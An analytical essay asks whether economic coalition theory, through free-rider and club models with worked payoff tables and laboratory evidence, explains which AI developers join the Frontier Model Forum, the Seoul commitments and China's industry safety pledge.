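# Who joins frontier AI safety coalitions, and whether coalition theory predicts it

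## The three coalitions and how to test a theory of who joins

A frontier AI safety coalition is a group of AI developers, named on a list of members, that accept shared duties or share resources to reduce severe risks from their most capable models. These are mainly risks to public safety, such as help with biological or chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Frontier developers are firms that train general-purpose models near the highest current capability. Since 2023 they have joined three main coalitions, all voluntary: a membership body run by American companies, a set of commitments from an international summit, and a pledge by Chinese industry.

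Economists have studied coalitions for decades, including environmental treaties between countries and research ventures between rival firms. Their models give several accounts of who joins, how large a coalition grows and what those outside it gain. Nobody built these models with AI developers in mind, so whether they predict who joins AI safety coalitions is an open question. The answer matters in practice because a government that relies on developers to regulate themselves needs to know whether the firms missing from a coalition stayed out to avoid its duties or are missing for a more mundane reason.

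### What the three coalitions are

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and the news list in the Forum's *Publications* shows no new members since. The Forum's executive director still counted six members when he testified on its behalf before a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). According to the Forum's *Membership*, a member must fund the Forum's work for at least three years, publish its own guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.

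The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for severe risks and describes what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, counts 16 signatories by late 2024. The landing page of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025.

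China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body, published its own *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. The document contains six promises: to set up safety teams and risk management, test models before release, protect data, secure infrastructure, disclose more about models and their limits, and pursue safety research. The first seventeen companies to sign included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

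| | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| Convenor | Four American developers | British and South Korean governments | China's AI Industry Alliance |
| Members at the start | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| Members now | 6 | More than 16 | At least 17 |
| Main duty | Pay fees, take part in joint work, show a safety record | Publish a safety framework | Set up safety teams, test models, disclose safety measures |
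| Who decides on entry | The Forum, under a board of member firms | The signing firm; the UK government keeps the list | The signing firm, as far as the text shows; the alliance keeps the list |

The last row of the table matters more for what follows than the head counts. *Exclusive membership* means that existing members decide who may join. The Forum is the example, since it admits firms against its own criteria and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the members sit on the board that oversees it. *Open membership* means that any firm that accepts the terms may join. The Seoul commitments appear to be open in this way to any developer willing to publish a safety framework.

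Both labels are approximate. "Exclusive" seems a better word for the Forum than "open", even though it publishes its criteria, because a criterion like a "track record of safety" takes judgement to apply, and the people who apply it answer to the existing members. A pledge may have terms that exclude nobody, but the hosts of a summit or the staff of a trade body may decide which firms hear about it before its launch, which gives them some control over the first list of signatories.

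### What members keep and what outsiders get

A *coalition* here is a group of firms that has a list of members and whose members accept shared duties or share resources. The six firms in the Forum are a coalition. An *outsider* is a firm that could belong to a coalition but does not. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is an outsider to the Forum today. A bank that only rents a model from one of the six firms is not an outsider, because it could not have joined.

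*Spillover* is the share of a coalition's gains that reaches outsiders. By the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to third-party assessments, which outsiders such as xAI can read as easily as members such as Amazon. Research grants can also benefit outsiders. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone with laboratory work on viruses. The AI Safety Fund, financed by the Forum's four founders and several philanthropies, supported the test, which safety teams, regulators and academics can all use.

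*Free-riding* means benefiting from a coalition's work while contributing less than its members do. xAI would be free-riding if it built its safety tests on the Forum's briefs and paid nothing towards them. The Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year. If all of it came from fees, members paid an average of about $500,000 each, which is too little to matter to a frontier developer. If any requirement of membership deters developers, it is more likely the duty to disclose risk guidelines and to keep a review process that can stop a product launch.

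An *excludable benefit* is a gain that members can keep from outsiders. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them and capabilities of concern. If one member finds a new jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards), it can warn the other five without telling firms outside the agreement. Meserole describes this private channel alongside the public website, so the Forum supplies both kinds of benefit.

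Members partly choose where the line between the two falls. A March 2025 issue brief on biological safety tests sorted results into three tiers: those fit for the public, those for trusted expert networks only, and those a firm should keep private. Moving a result from one tier to another changes how much outsiders gain. A model that treats spillover as a fixed number, as the worked examples do, leaves out this choice.

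### Why a firm may be missing from a list

It is tempting to read every absence as a decision. There are at least five reasons why a developer may not be on a list:

- It did not yet exist. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in June 2024, could not have signed at Seoul the month before.
- It did not qualify. When the Forum began, xAI had only just launched and had released no model, while the founders, as Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported, wanted members that were developing and deploying frontier models.
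- Nobody asked it. OpenAI is missing from the Chinese list, and presumably no one at the alliance ever sent it an invitation.
- It asked, and the members refused. Refusals tend to leave no public trace. The Forum's membership page names the members and gives an address for enquiries, and it lists no applicants.
- It declined. The firm existed, qualified, had a real chance to join and chose not to.

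Only declining is evidence of a choice to stay out. The other four reflect timing, entry rules, whom the convenor invited, or existing members' preferences.

Futurism's coverage of the Forum's launch in July 2023 listed Meta and Musk's new company among the notable absentees. Meta's absence has at least three possible explanations, which are hard to tell apart. Meta may have declined to join, perhaps because it released its models openly and did not want rivals' standards applied to that practice. The four founders may never have asked it. Or Meta may not have qualified, since the founders' announcement defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, and Meta's best model at the time trailed OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta joined ten months later, but that doesn't rule out any of the three. Someone who believes either that firms free-ride or that incumbents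 keep rivals out can therefore count Meta's initial absence as a supporting case.

Suppose that ten firms could have joined a coalition and six did. If the coalition invited only those six, the membership list shows whom it wanted, but not whether the other four would have joined. If it invited all ten and four declined, the list shows which firms found the terms worth accepting. The list is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an invitation that became public, a statement from a firm or a report of a refused application.

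The problem is milder under open membership. If any firm can sign and the terms are public, a developer that knows of the pledge and leaves it unsigned for two years has in effect declined. Absences from the Seoul and Chinese lists should therefore be easier to interpret than absences from the Forum, provided that the firm existed and had some reason to think the pledge was meant for it. A firm's presence on an open list reflects only its own decision to sign. Exclusive membership also depends on the coalition's decision to admit the firm, and a theory about only one of these decisions can get the other wrong.

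### What a fair test needs

Testing these theories against each other requires evidence on which their predictions differ. On the free-rider account, a coalition stays small because firms do better outside it, where they still receive the spillover. On the club account, it stays small because the members share excludable benefits and have reasons to limit who gets them. The Forum has six members after three years, which fits both accounts, so its size can't distinguish them. Evidence that qualified firms decline invitations would favour the free-rider account, while evidence that members reject qualified applicants would favour the club account. On the low-cost pledge account, many firms sign when the terms require little beyond what they already do, so its distinctive prediction is about how the number of signatories changes as the duties become more demanding. A fourth account, of rival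 alliances, concerns which firms end up together.

A test also needs a list of the firms that could have joined, which the analyst should draw up by a rule before looking at who did. The size of this pool matters because six members are three quarters of a pool of eight but only a fifth of a pool of thirty, which would make the same coalition look like a failure. One possible rule comes from the Forum's definition, which counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capability, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under this rule, a developer can trail the leader by most of a year and still be in the pool.

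The rule was also stricter at first, when the founders asked for models beyond the most advanced ones then in existence. In 2023 the Forum wanted firms that develop *and* deploy frontier models. It now asks for the ability to develop *or* deploy them at scale, which might let in a cloud company that mainly serves models made by others. The Forum therefore has two pools, one for July 2023 and a larger one for today, and a firm that counts as unqualified in the first may count as an outsider in the second.

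The Chinese list consists of legal entities, so ByteDance appears as Beijing Volcano Engine, its cloud business, and DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, a literal translation of its Chinese name. A researcher who searched the English text for either brand would wrongly record the company as absent. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant are listed as two signatories, but it is debatable whether they made two decisions or one.

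The last requirement is the date each firm joined. With dates, one can check whether the firm's own models, the terms, the benefits on offer, or outside pressure had changed by the time it joined. However, the UK government's page records when its list changed, and a firm may have agreed to the terms well before that. The latest possible date for those additions is therefore 7 February 2025, but the firms may have joined earlier.

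Even a test that meets all these conditions will be weak, because there are so few cases. Three coalitions give only three observations about size. The lists of six Forum members, 16 first signatories at Seoul and 17 in China have 39 entries but cover only 32 firms, because all six Forum members also signed at Seoul, and Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed both there and in China. The firms' decisions were not independent either. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum one day before the British government published the Seoul commitments, which both had signed. Each firm's two memberships probably reflect a single decision about how to appear at a summit, so they should not count as two confirmations of a theory.

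With so few cases, almost any theory can be made to fit once the membership lists are known. If Meta had stayed out of the Forum, one could have explained that as free-riding. Since Meta joined, one can say that the excludable benefits must have grown. Neither outcome supports a theory that explains both equally well. Most of the record that economists could use is already public, so nearly every test on it is a test after the fact.

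The four accounts can also be tested on a coalition that has not yet formed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation, modelled on the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* puts the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. Supporters of each account can predict now whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the other half of the Forum, will join, and in what order. If Microsoft is invited early and does not respond, that will support the free-riding account. The club account will gain support if Microsoft asks to join and the three founders delay admitting it.

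## The free-rider account of small coalitions

Safety work by one AI developer can lower a risk that other developers share. Suppose Google delays a model for two months to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and the tests lead to a fix that prevents an attack. OpenAI, Meta and xAI benefit too, because an attack could hurt their staff and customers as easily as Google's and could bring harsh regulation on the whole industry. Only Google loses two months of sales, so each firm wants the work done but would prefer another firm to do it.

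According to the free-rider account, safety coalitions stay small because their members take on costly duties to produce a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who contributed nothing. Even a firm that believes the risks are severe and wants the coalition to succeed may do better by staying out.

### When a coalition holds together

The usual test of whether a coalition will last comes from research on price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price. The remaining firms sell at the same high price without restricting output, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers in 1950, writing that the promoter of a merger receives from each firm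 "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

A member may still do better by staying, because its departure would lower the price, and it could lose more from the lower price than it would gain from selling freely. d'Aspremont and colleagues therefore compared what a member earns now with what it would earn after its departure had lowered the price. A coalition has *internal stability* if no member would do better by leaving, and *external stability* if no outsider would do better by joining.

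D'Aspremont and colleagues also proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. One can find it by starting with a single firm and letting others join one at a time for as long as joining pays. Each new member gained by joining, so it would lose by leaving. The process ends when the next firm prefers to stay out or when no firms are left. In their example, the only stable cartel has three members in any industry with more than three firms.

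### The standard model and its numbers

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied the same reasoning to pollution treaties. No court can force a country to stay in a treaty, so staying has to be in each member's interest. Voluntary safety coalitions are in much the same position, and the standard model applies to them if countries are replaced with firms and pollution control with safety effort.

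Each of n firms chooses an amount of effort, q. A firm gains b for every unit of effort that anyone makes, and its own effort costs it (c/2)q², so each extra unit costs more than the last. A firm outside the coalition adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it gains from that unit, which happens at b/c. The k members of the coalition choose the effort that is best for them jointly, so each counts the benefit to all k members and chooses kb/c.

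Total effort, in units of b/c, is then k² from the members plus n − k from the outsiders. Everyone enjoys all of it. A member pays k²/2 for its own share of the work and an outsider pays 1/2, in units of b²/c. So a member earns k²/2 − k + n, and an outsider earns k² + n − k − 1/2. With six firms the numbers are:

| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | A member earns | A member would earn by leaving | An outsider earns |
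|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | – | – | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 25.5 | – |

Each firm would earn 18 in a coalition of six, compared with 5.5 if there were no coalition. But any one of the six could earn 25.5 by leaving. Members of a coalition of four also have a reason to leave, since each earns 10 inside and could earn 11.5 outside. In a coalition of three, a member earns 7.5 whether it stays or leaves.

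The coalition is limited to three members because a firm in any larger one gains by leaving. A firm that leaves a coalition of k cuts its own effort from k units to one. Each of the other k − 1 members also cuts its effort by one unit, because it no longer takes the leaver's benefit into account. Total effort falls by 2(k − 1), so the leaver loses that much benefit, but it saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. At k = 3 the loss and the saving are both 4. At k = 4 the firm loses 6 and saves 7.5, and the gap widens as k grows.

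A coalition of two is also technically stable, because an outsider earns 7.5 whether or not it joins. In a 1995 report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett breaks the tie by assuming that an indifferent country joins, which gives a coalition of three.

This result does not depend on b or c, or on the number of firms once there are at least three. The number of firms does affect how much a coalition of three achieves. With six firms, it achieves about a third of the gain from full cooperation. In Barrett's example with ten countries, a treaty of three raises the total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves 12% of the possible gain. With thirty firms, the same formulas give a little over 1%.

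### What happens when the assumptions change

In this model, three members stay together because the others would do less if one left. It is doubtful that AI safety coalitions work this way. Each firm that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, and the promise is the same whether sixteen firms signed or ten. If nobody responds to a departure, the firm that leaves loses only the benefit of its own extra effort, k − 1, and saves (k² − 1)/2. The saving exceeds the loss for every coalition of two or more, so none is stable. Any fixed duty above b/c has this problem, because b/c is the best level of effort for a firm whatever the others do. A coalition with fixed duties can survive only if they require little more than its members would do anyway, which is the starting point of the low-cost pledge account.

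The predicted coalition size of three also depends on the shape of costs and benefits. Barrett's report for the FAO compares four versions of the model. One with a different cost curve gives a stable coalition of two. Another, in which each extra unit of effort brings less benefit but costs the same, gives no coalition. If the cost of each extra unit rises instead, the coalition can include any number of countries from none to all, depending on the parameters. However, when many countries are involved, this version produces large coalitions only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. It seems best to treat "three" as an illustration and give more weight to the general result that large coalitions tend to form where cooperation adds little.

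All of these versions assume that the benefit depends on *total* effort. This assumption fits safety research, where a good test helps everyone regardless of who designed it. It fits less well if the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer. Google then gains nothing from extra caution while a rival releases a dangerous model, but it can't free-ride on the others' caution either, because its own carelessness would lower safety for everyone, including itself. Firms would have to coordinate on a common standard, and free-riding would be less of a worry. Which description fits frontier AI better probably depends on the risk.

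Frontier developers also differ widely. In the standard model, identical firms would each rather stay out of the coalition, and nothing determines which three join. Barrett points out that it is easier to see who would join if some firms gain more from safety than others. But unequal gains can also break up a coalition. Suppose that one of the six firms gains 3b from each unit of effort, perhaps because it has the most business to lose in a disaster, and the other five gain b. If the large firm forms a coalition with one small firm, they maximize their joint payoff by each contributing four units of effort. The large firm earns 28, up from 19.5 with no coalition. The small firm earns 4 but would earn 7.5 by leaving, so it leaves.

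The large firm could fix this by paying the small one to join. Any payment between 3.5 and 8.5 leaves both better off than they would be apart. The payment might be money, computing time or staff. The standard model rules out such payments, and the Frontier Model Forum charges its members fees, so a small firm would pay to join instead of being paid.

Side payments can also enlarge a coalition of identical firms, but only if the founders have committed themselves to stay, a condition that Carraro and Siniscalco identified in 1993. Suppose that three of the six firms have formed a coalition and want a fourth. The recruit earns 11.5 outside and would earn 10 inside, so it needs 1.5 to join. The three founders can pay 0.5 each and still go from 7.5 to 9.5, but without the commitment, each could then leave and earn 11.5. Committed founders can even bring in all three remaining firms by giving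 each 7.5. The recruits then earn 25.5 each and the founders earn 10.5, up from 7.5. Finus (2004) objects in *Modesty pays* that models with transfers neglect the free-rider problems that come with having donors.

A minimum participation rule, under which duties apply only if a set number of firms accept them, is cheaper. If the number is six, all six firms accept, because each earns 18 by accepting and only 5.5 if it refuses and the agreement collapses. If the number is four, exactly four join. None of them wants to end the agreement by leaving, and a fifth firm would earn 13.5 inside and 17.5 outside. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, describe the extreme case, in which one departure ends the agreement for everybody, and cite the Maastricht treaty as an example. In that case, any coalition that leaves its members better off than no coalition is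 stable.

A minimum-participation rule depends on a threat that the members might not carry out. If one firm of six refuses to join, the other five can each earn 13.5 by going ahead without it, but only 5.5 by giving up. A firm that expects them to go ahead will refuse and collect 25.5. As far as their published terms show, none of the three main AI coalitions has such a rule.

The standard model also assumes that firms choose once, although real developers deal with one another for years and can retaliate. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a repeated version in which countries cannot rely on punishments they would later agree to drop. In that version, too, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that as many as 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, while even three cannot on others.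 The number falls as the gains from cooperation rise, so cooperation is again hardest where it would matter most.

Finally, the model allows only one coalition. The 1997 survey by Carraro and Siniscalco reports that if outsiders can form their own, several small coalitions tend to form and a single coalition of everyone never does. If players are identical and don't adjust their effort to what others do, one possible outcome is separate coalitions of three. Six firms would then split into two trios, and each firm would earn 13.5, compared with 7.5 for a member of a lone trio. The existence of several AI safety coalitions is therefore consistent with the account, although the account doesn't predict which firms would join together.

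### What people do in the laboratory

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people form small coalitions and tolerate free-riders. At a University of Amsterdam laboratory, players in groups of four each received 20 points a round, to keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot earned all four players 0.4 points each in one version of the game and 0.65 in another. A player always earned more by keeping a point, but the group earned the most if everyone put in everything.

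Before contributing, the players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all 20 points. Those who were willing learned how many others were too and then voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Its members shared a cost of two points. Everyone else could benefit from the pot without contributing to it. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds, and 44 people played each version.

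If players care only about their own points, theory predicts a three-member organisation in the 0.4 version. Each member earns about 23.3 points, more than the 20 everyone has if nobody contributes, while the fourth player contributes nothing and earns 44. In a two-member organisation, each member would earn only 15. In the 0.65 version, theory predicts two members.

The players usually formed larger organisations than predicted. In the 0.4 version, 83% of the organisations that formed had all four members and only 16% had the predicted three. In the 0.65 version, 68% had all four and 11% had two. Some players did hold out, but the smaller groups that were ready to form an organisation often voted it down. In the 0.4 version, groups of three willing players went ahead 23% of the time, compared with 69% for groups of four. In the 0.65 version, groups of two went ahead 38% of the time, compared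 with 91% for groups of four.

Players often gave up a gain of three points when accepting it would have let a fourth player earn 44. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair outcomes. Players were more willing to accept a three-person organisation in the 0.65 version, where refusing lost them more points, which supports this explanation. But the same four people played together for 20 rounds, so they may also have refused in order to push the holdout into joining next time. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two motives.

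Because of these refusals, organisations formed only 43% of the time in the 0.4 version and 61% of the time in the 0.65 version. Even so, the option to form one raised average contributions in the 0.4 version to 10.6 points, from 5.0 in groups without the option. In the 0.65 version, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain in the 2006 working-paper version of their study that most earlier experiments gave players no chance to free-ride on other people's membership. In one of these, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, players could move between a regime that allowed punishment of individuals and one that did not. Most eventually chose the regime with punishment, and contributions rose to the maximum. The contrast suggests that it is much easier to get people to join when outsiders don't share in the benefits,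 which is the situation the club account describes.

How far this carries over to AI developers is uncertain. The players earned about €24 each, and a company's board may care less about fairness than they did. But developers, unlike the players, compete for customers. A rival that skips two months of testing may take sales from firms that don't, so a developer has a commercial reason to refuse duties that its rivals escape. If developers behave like the players in Amsterdam, a coalition with costly duties will either include nearly all the serious competitors or fail to form, whereas the standard model predicts that a small coalition will go ahead anyway.

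### What the account predicts for AI developers

The first prediction is that few firms will join if the duties require much more effort than a firm would make for its own reasons. In the six-firm example, suppose that members choose half the effort that would be best for them jointly, so that each of six members makes three units of effort instead of six. A member then earns 13.5 and would earn 13 by leaving, provided that the remaining five also reduced their effort. Because all six firms stay, this modest agreement produces a total effort of 18, compared with 12 from a more demanding coalition of three and the three firms outside it.

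Treaties offer some limited support. According to the FAO report, 81 countries signed the International Plant Protection Convention, which requires less of them than regional plant-protection agreements do. The comparison is only suggestive, because fewer countries could join a regional agreement.

The account also predicts that outsiders gain from the coalition and do less than its members. In the standard model an outsider makes the same effort, b/c, whether or not a coalition exists, so it does less than members but no less than it did before. Outsiders cut back in response to others' efforts only if benefits diminish as total effort grows. Evidence that xAI does less safety work than Forum members would fit both versions, while evidence that it reduced its work after the Forum began would favour the version with diminishing benefits.

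If firms decline invitations to join, that would favour the free-rider account over the club account, because a firm that already gets most of the benefit without joining has little reason to accept. Such a firm should also have no reason to join later unless something changes, such as the terms, the benefits reserved for members or the pressure on firms that stay out. It would be hard to explain under the free-rider account why a firm would ask to join a demanding coalition on unchanged terms without being pressed or paid to.

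## The club account of closed coalitions

According to the club account, coalitions stay small because members turn firms away. Members share benefits that they can withhold from outsiders, so outsiders fall behind and ask to join on the existing terms, without being paid to. These requests are hard to explain with the free-rider account. Members may still refuse, because any firm they admit is also a competitor.

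*Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) cites a lawsuit by Dean Witter, the company behind the Discover card, against the Visa network for denying it membership. Visa argued that its rules protected its past investments and that admitting Dean Witter would weaken competition between the two cards. A federal appeals court ruled for Visa in 1994. In mobile telephones, Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel shared their patents on the GSM standard with one another but not with other firms. By 1996 the five had 85% of the market for GSM equipment, according to *Contractually Stable Alliances* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2014).

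Much of the theory concerns research joint ventures, in which rival firms share research costs or results and still compete in the market.

### Six firms that share a cost saving

The main model comes from Bloch's *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (1995). Firms first form groups and then compete, each for its own profit. A firm's unit cost falls in proportion to the size of its group, with no spillover to outsiders.

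Suppose that six identical firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. A group of k firms lowers each member's unit cost by k, and a firm on its own counts as a group of one. Each firm then produces (A + g)/7, and its profit is the square of its output. A measures the size of the market and equals the highest price any customer would pay minus a firm's unit cost before any saving. The term g depends on how the firms group themselves and equals seven times the firm's own saving minus the total savings of all six firms.

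If k firms form a group and the rest stay alone, a member's g is 7k − k² − (6 − k), which simplifies to 8k − k² − 6. The table also covers the case where the firms left out form a second group.

| Size of the group | Member's g, others alone | Outsider's g, others alone | Member's g, others combined | Outsider's g, others combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −1 | −6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
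| 4 | 10 | −11 | 8 | −6 |
| 5 | 9 | −19 | 9 | −19 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 6 | – |

If outsiders stay alone, the coalition stops at four members. A fifth member would lower each existing member's cost by one more unit, which adds 7 to its g. But the whole industry's savings would rise by 8, because the newcomer's own saving would jump from one unit to five. Each of the four would therefore lose 1, so they don't want a fifth member, even though the fifth firm wants to join because it would go from −11 to 9.

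The two excluded firms can respond by forming their own group, which raises their g from −11 to −6 and lowers the four members' g from 10 to 8. Founders who expect this will admit a fifth firm, which gives them a g of 9, but not the sixth, which would reduce it to 6.

Bloch's model of negotiation produces the same outcome. One firm proposes a group, which forms only if every invited firm accepts. A firm that refuses makes the next proposal, and no firm can join a group once it has formed. Mauleon and colleagues state that, in general, the size of the larger group is the whole number closest to (3n + 1)/4, where n is the number of firms. With six firms, the formula gives 4.75, so the larger group has five members.

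In a market where A is 41, each firm earns 36 if all six stay alone and 45 if all six share. If five share, each of the five earns 51 and the sixth earns 10, much less than the 36 it would earn if no group had formed. In the public-good model of the free-rider account, by contrast, a coalition makes outsiders better off.

### Open and exclusive membership

Bloch's negotiation is a case of exclusive membership. Under open membership, where the same six firms have to accept anyone who wants to join, all six end up in one group. The last outsider raises its g from −19 to 6 by joining, and the five founders can't prevent it, although each founder's g drops from 9 to 6. They could leave together and start again, but the sixth firm could follow them.

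Yi proved this for a wider class of markets. With identical firms and no spillovers, a firm always gains by moving to a group at least as large as its own, so under open membership the only stable outcome is one group containing the whole industry. That outcome is also best for customers, because every firm's costs are as low as possible and total output is highest. In one example with four firms, a closed group of three reduces the total benefit to firms and customers by 21.5%.

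The outsider can sometimes buy its way in. When A is 41, membership is worth 35 to the sixth firm and costs the other five a total of 30, so any fee between 30 and 35 leaves all six better off. When A is 24, membership is worth 17.9 and costs the five 19.3, so no fee can benefit both sides. Yi explains that admitting the last firm lowers the market price, and the firms together can lose more from the lower price than they save in costs.

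Even where a coalition can charge a fee, it may set the fee high to keep firms out. Yi argues that members have a strategic reason to charge more than they need to recover their investment. Sematech, a research venture that American chipmakers founded in 1988, charged members 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Small firms complained that the fee discriminated against them. The cap also meant that very large members paid a smaller share of their sales than mid-sized ones.

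The model still predicts five members out of six in two other versions that Yi considers, one with costs inversely proportional to the size of the group and one with savings that grow with the square of its size. If savings grow exponentially, the members admit everyone, because each newcomer adds more than the last.

How closely the firms compete matters more. In a version of Bloch's model with differentiated products, a number between 0 and 1 measures how much a rival's output lowers a firm's price, where 1 means the products are identical. With six firms, the members admit everyone once this number falls below 0.4. On the club account, then, members should be less willing to admit a direct rival than a developer that sells to different customers.

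The result for open membership depends heavily on the firms being identical. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) lets some firms save more than others from each additional member. In one case that fits its conditions, four firms save 1, 3, 5 and 6 units for each member of their group. The last three form a group and the first stays out, although it could join for free. Joining would increase its own saving from one unit to four, but it would also increase its three rivals' total savings from 42 units to 56, which would hurt it more than its own extra saving would help.

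This makes a developer's absence from a coalition harder to interpret. In Belleflamme's case, nobody refused the first firm, and it isn't free-riding, since it gets nothing from the group. A developer may likewise decline to join because it would learn little and its knowledge would help its rivals a lot, a reason that neither the exclusion account nor the free-riding account emphasizes.

### What happens when knowledge leaks

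So far outsiders have received nothing from the group. Suppose instead that five firms form a group and the sixth receives a share s of what each member gains by cooperating. A member of a five-firm group gets four units more than a firm alone, so the outsider receives 4s. The outsider's g rises to 24s − 19, and each member's g falls to 9 − 4s. If the sixth firm joins, all six have a g of 6.

| Share that leaks to the outsider | Member's g | Outsider's g | Outsider's gain in g from joining |
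|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −19 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 8 | −13 | 19 |
| 1/2 | 7 | −7 | 13 |
| 3/4 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

When s reaches three quarters, the members no longer want to exclude the sixth firm, because it already has most of their knowledge and would bring its own if it joined. The coalition leaves the excluded firm better off than if no coalition had formed, as the free-rider account assumes, only when s is above five sixths.

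At s = 1, joining is worth so little that even a modest fee keeps the firm out. In the market where A is 41, the firm would pay up to 35 to join if nothing leaked, but less than 2 if everything did. At this point the club account becomes the free-rider account, in which the members would like the sixth firm to join but it prefers to stay outside and save the fee.

The main results on research joint ventures also differ in what they assume about spillover. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, allow spillover to vary between firms that do their research separately. Their joint venture includes the whole industry, so there is no membership rule to test. They found that if firms share results but each decides alone how much to spend, costs fall less and prices are higher than without cooperation. A firm has less reason to invest in research that its rivals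 will receive in full. A venture that also sets spending jointly gives the highest combined benefit to firms and customers, at least when firms compete in quantities. For a safety coalition, this suggests that an agreement to share findings could reduce research if it doesn't specify how much each member should do.

Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, does ask how many firms join. Members of the venture share all their knowledge with each other, and outsiders receive anywhere from none to all of it. The best size for the venture is the whole industry, but it is usually smaller. Heumesser (2008) reviews this literature in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* and reports that the members would lose if the venture grew further. Membership is therefore exclusive in practice, since the insiders set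 the limit.

When spillovers are high, free-riding becomes the main obstacle. Yi and Shin studied this case in a 2000 journal article, whose working-paper version is *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi 1998). As Heumesser explains, they assume that knowledge passes between coalitions as easily as within them. Members of each coalition set research spending to maximize joint profit. A coalition of the whole industry would be best, but it rarely forms under either membership rule.

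High spillovers also reverse the ranking of the two rules. Yi and Shin found that exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research than open membership does. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, found more generally that exclusive membership makes agreements that benefit outsiders easier to sustain. This may be partly because a firm can always rejoin an open coalition after leaving, but may not be readmitted to a closed one. Open membership may therefore do harm when outsiders also benefit from what members share, though it helps when members can keep those benefits to themselves.

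*Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures* (Greenlee, 2005) models firms that share research without maximizing joint profits, under a rule that lets ventures limit their membership. The model predicts at most three ventures over much of the range of spillovers. The club account is therefore as compatible with several rival coalitions as with one coalition that leaves out a few firms.

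### Which firms enter research joint ventures

The empirical studies mostly concern who took part, and they support only part of the club account. Using data on European ventures, Hernán, Marín and Siotis (2003) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation* that large firms and firms that had taken part before were more likely to participate. Participation was also higher in industries that are concentrated, that spend heavily on research, or where knowledge spreads easily between firms.

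The last finding fits poorly with a simple version of the free-rider account, in which easy spillovers give firms a reason to stay out. One explanation is that firms join to get something back for knowledge they would lose anyway. Wölfl (1998), in *Spillover Effects*, found support for this motive in firm-level data, with some evidence that it is stronger in larger firms. But public programmes subsidised many of the European ventures, and a subsidy makes joining more attractive regardless of spillovers, so the finding may not apply to coalitions that charge their members.

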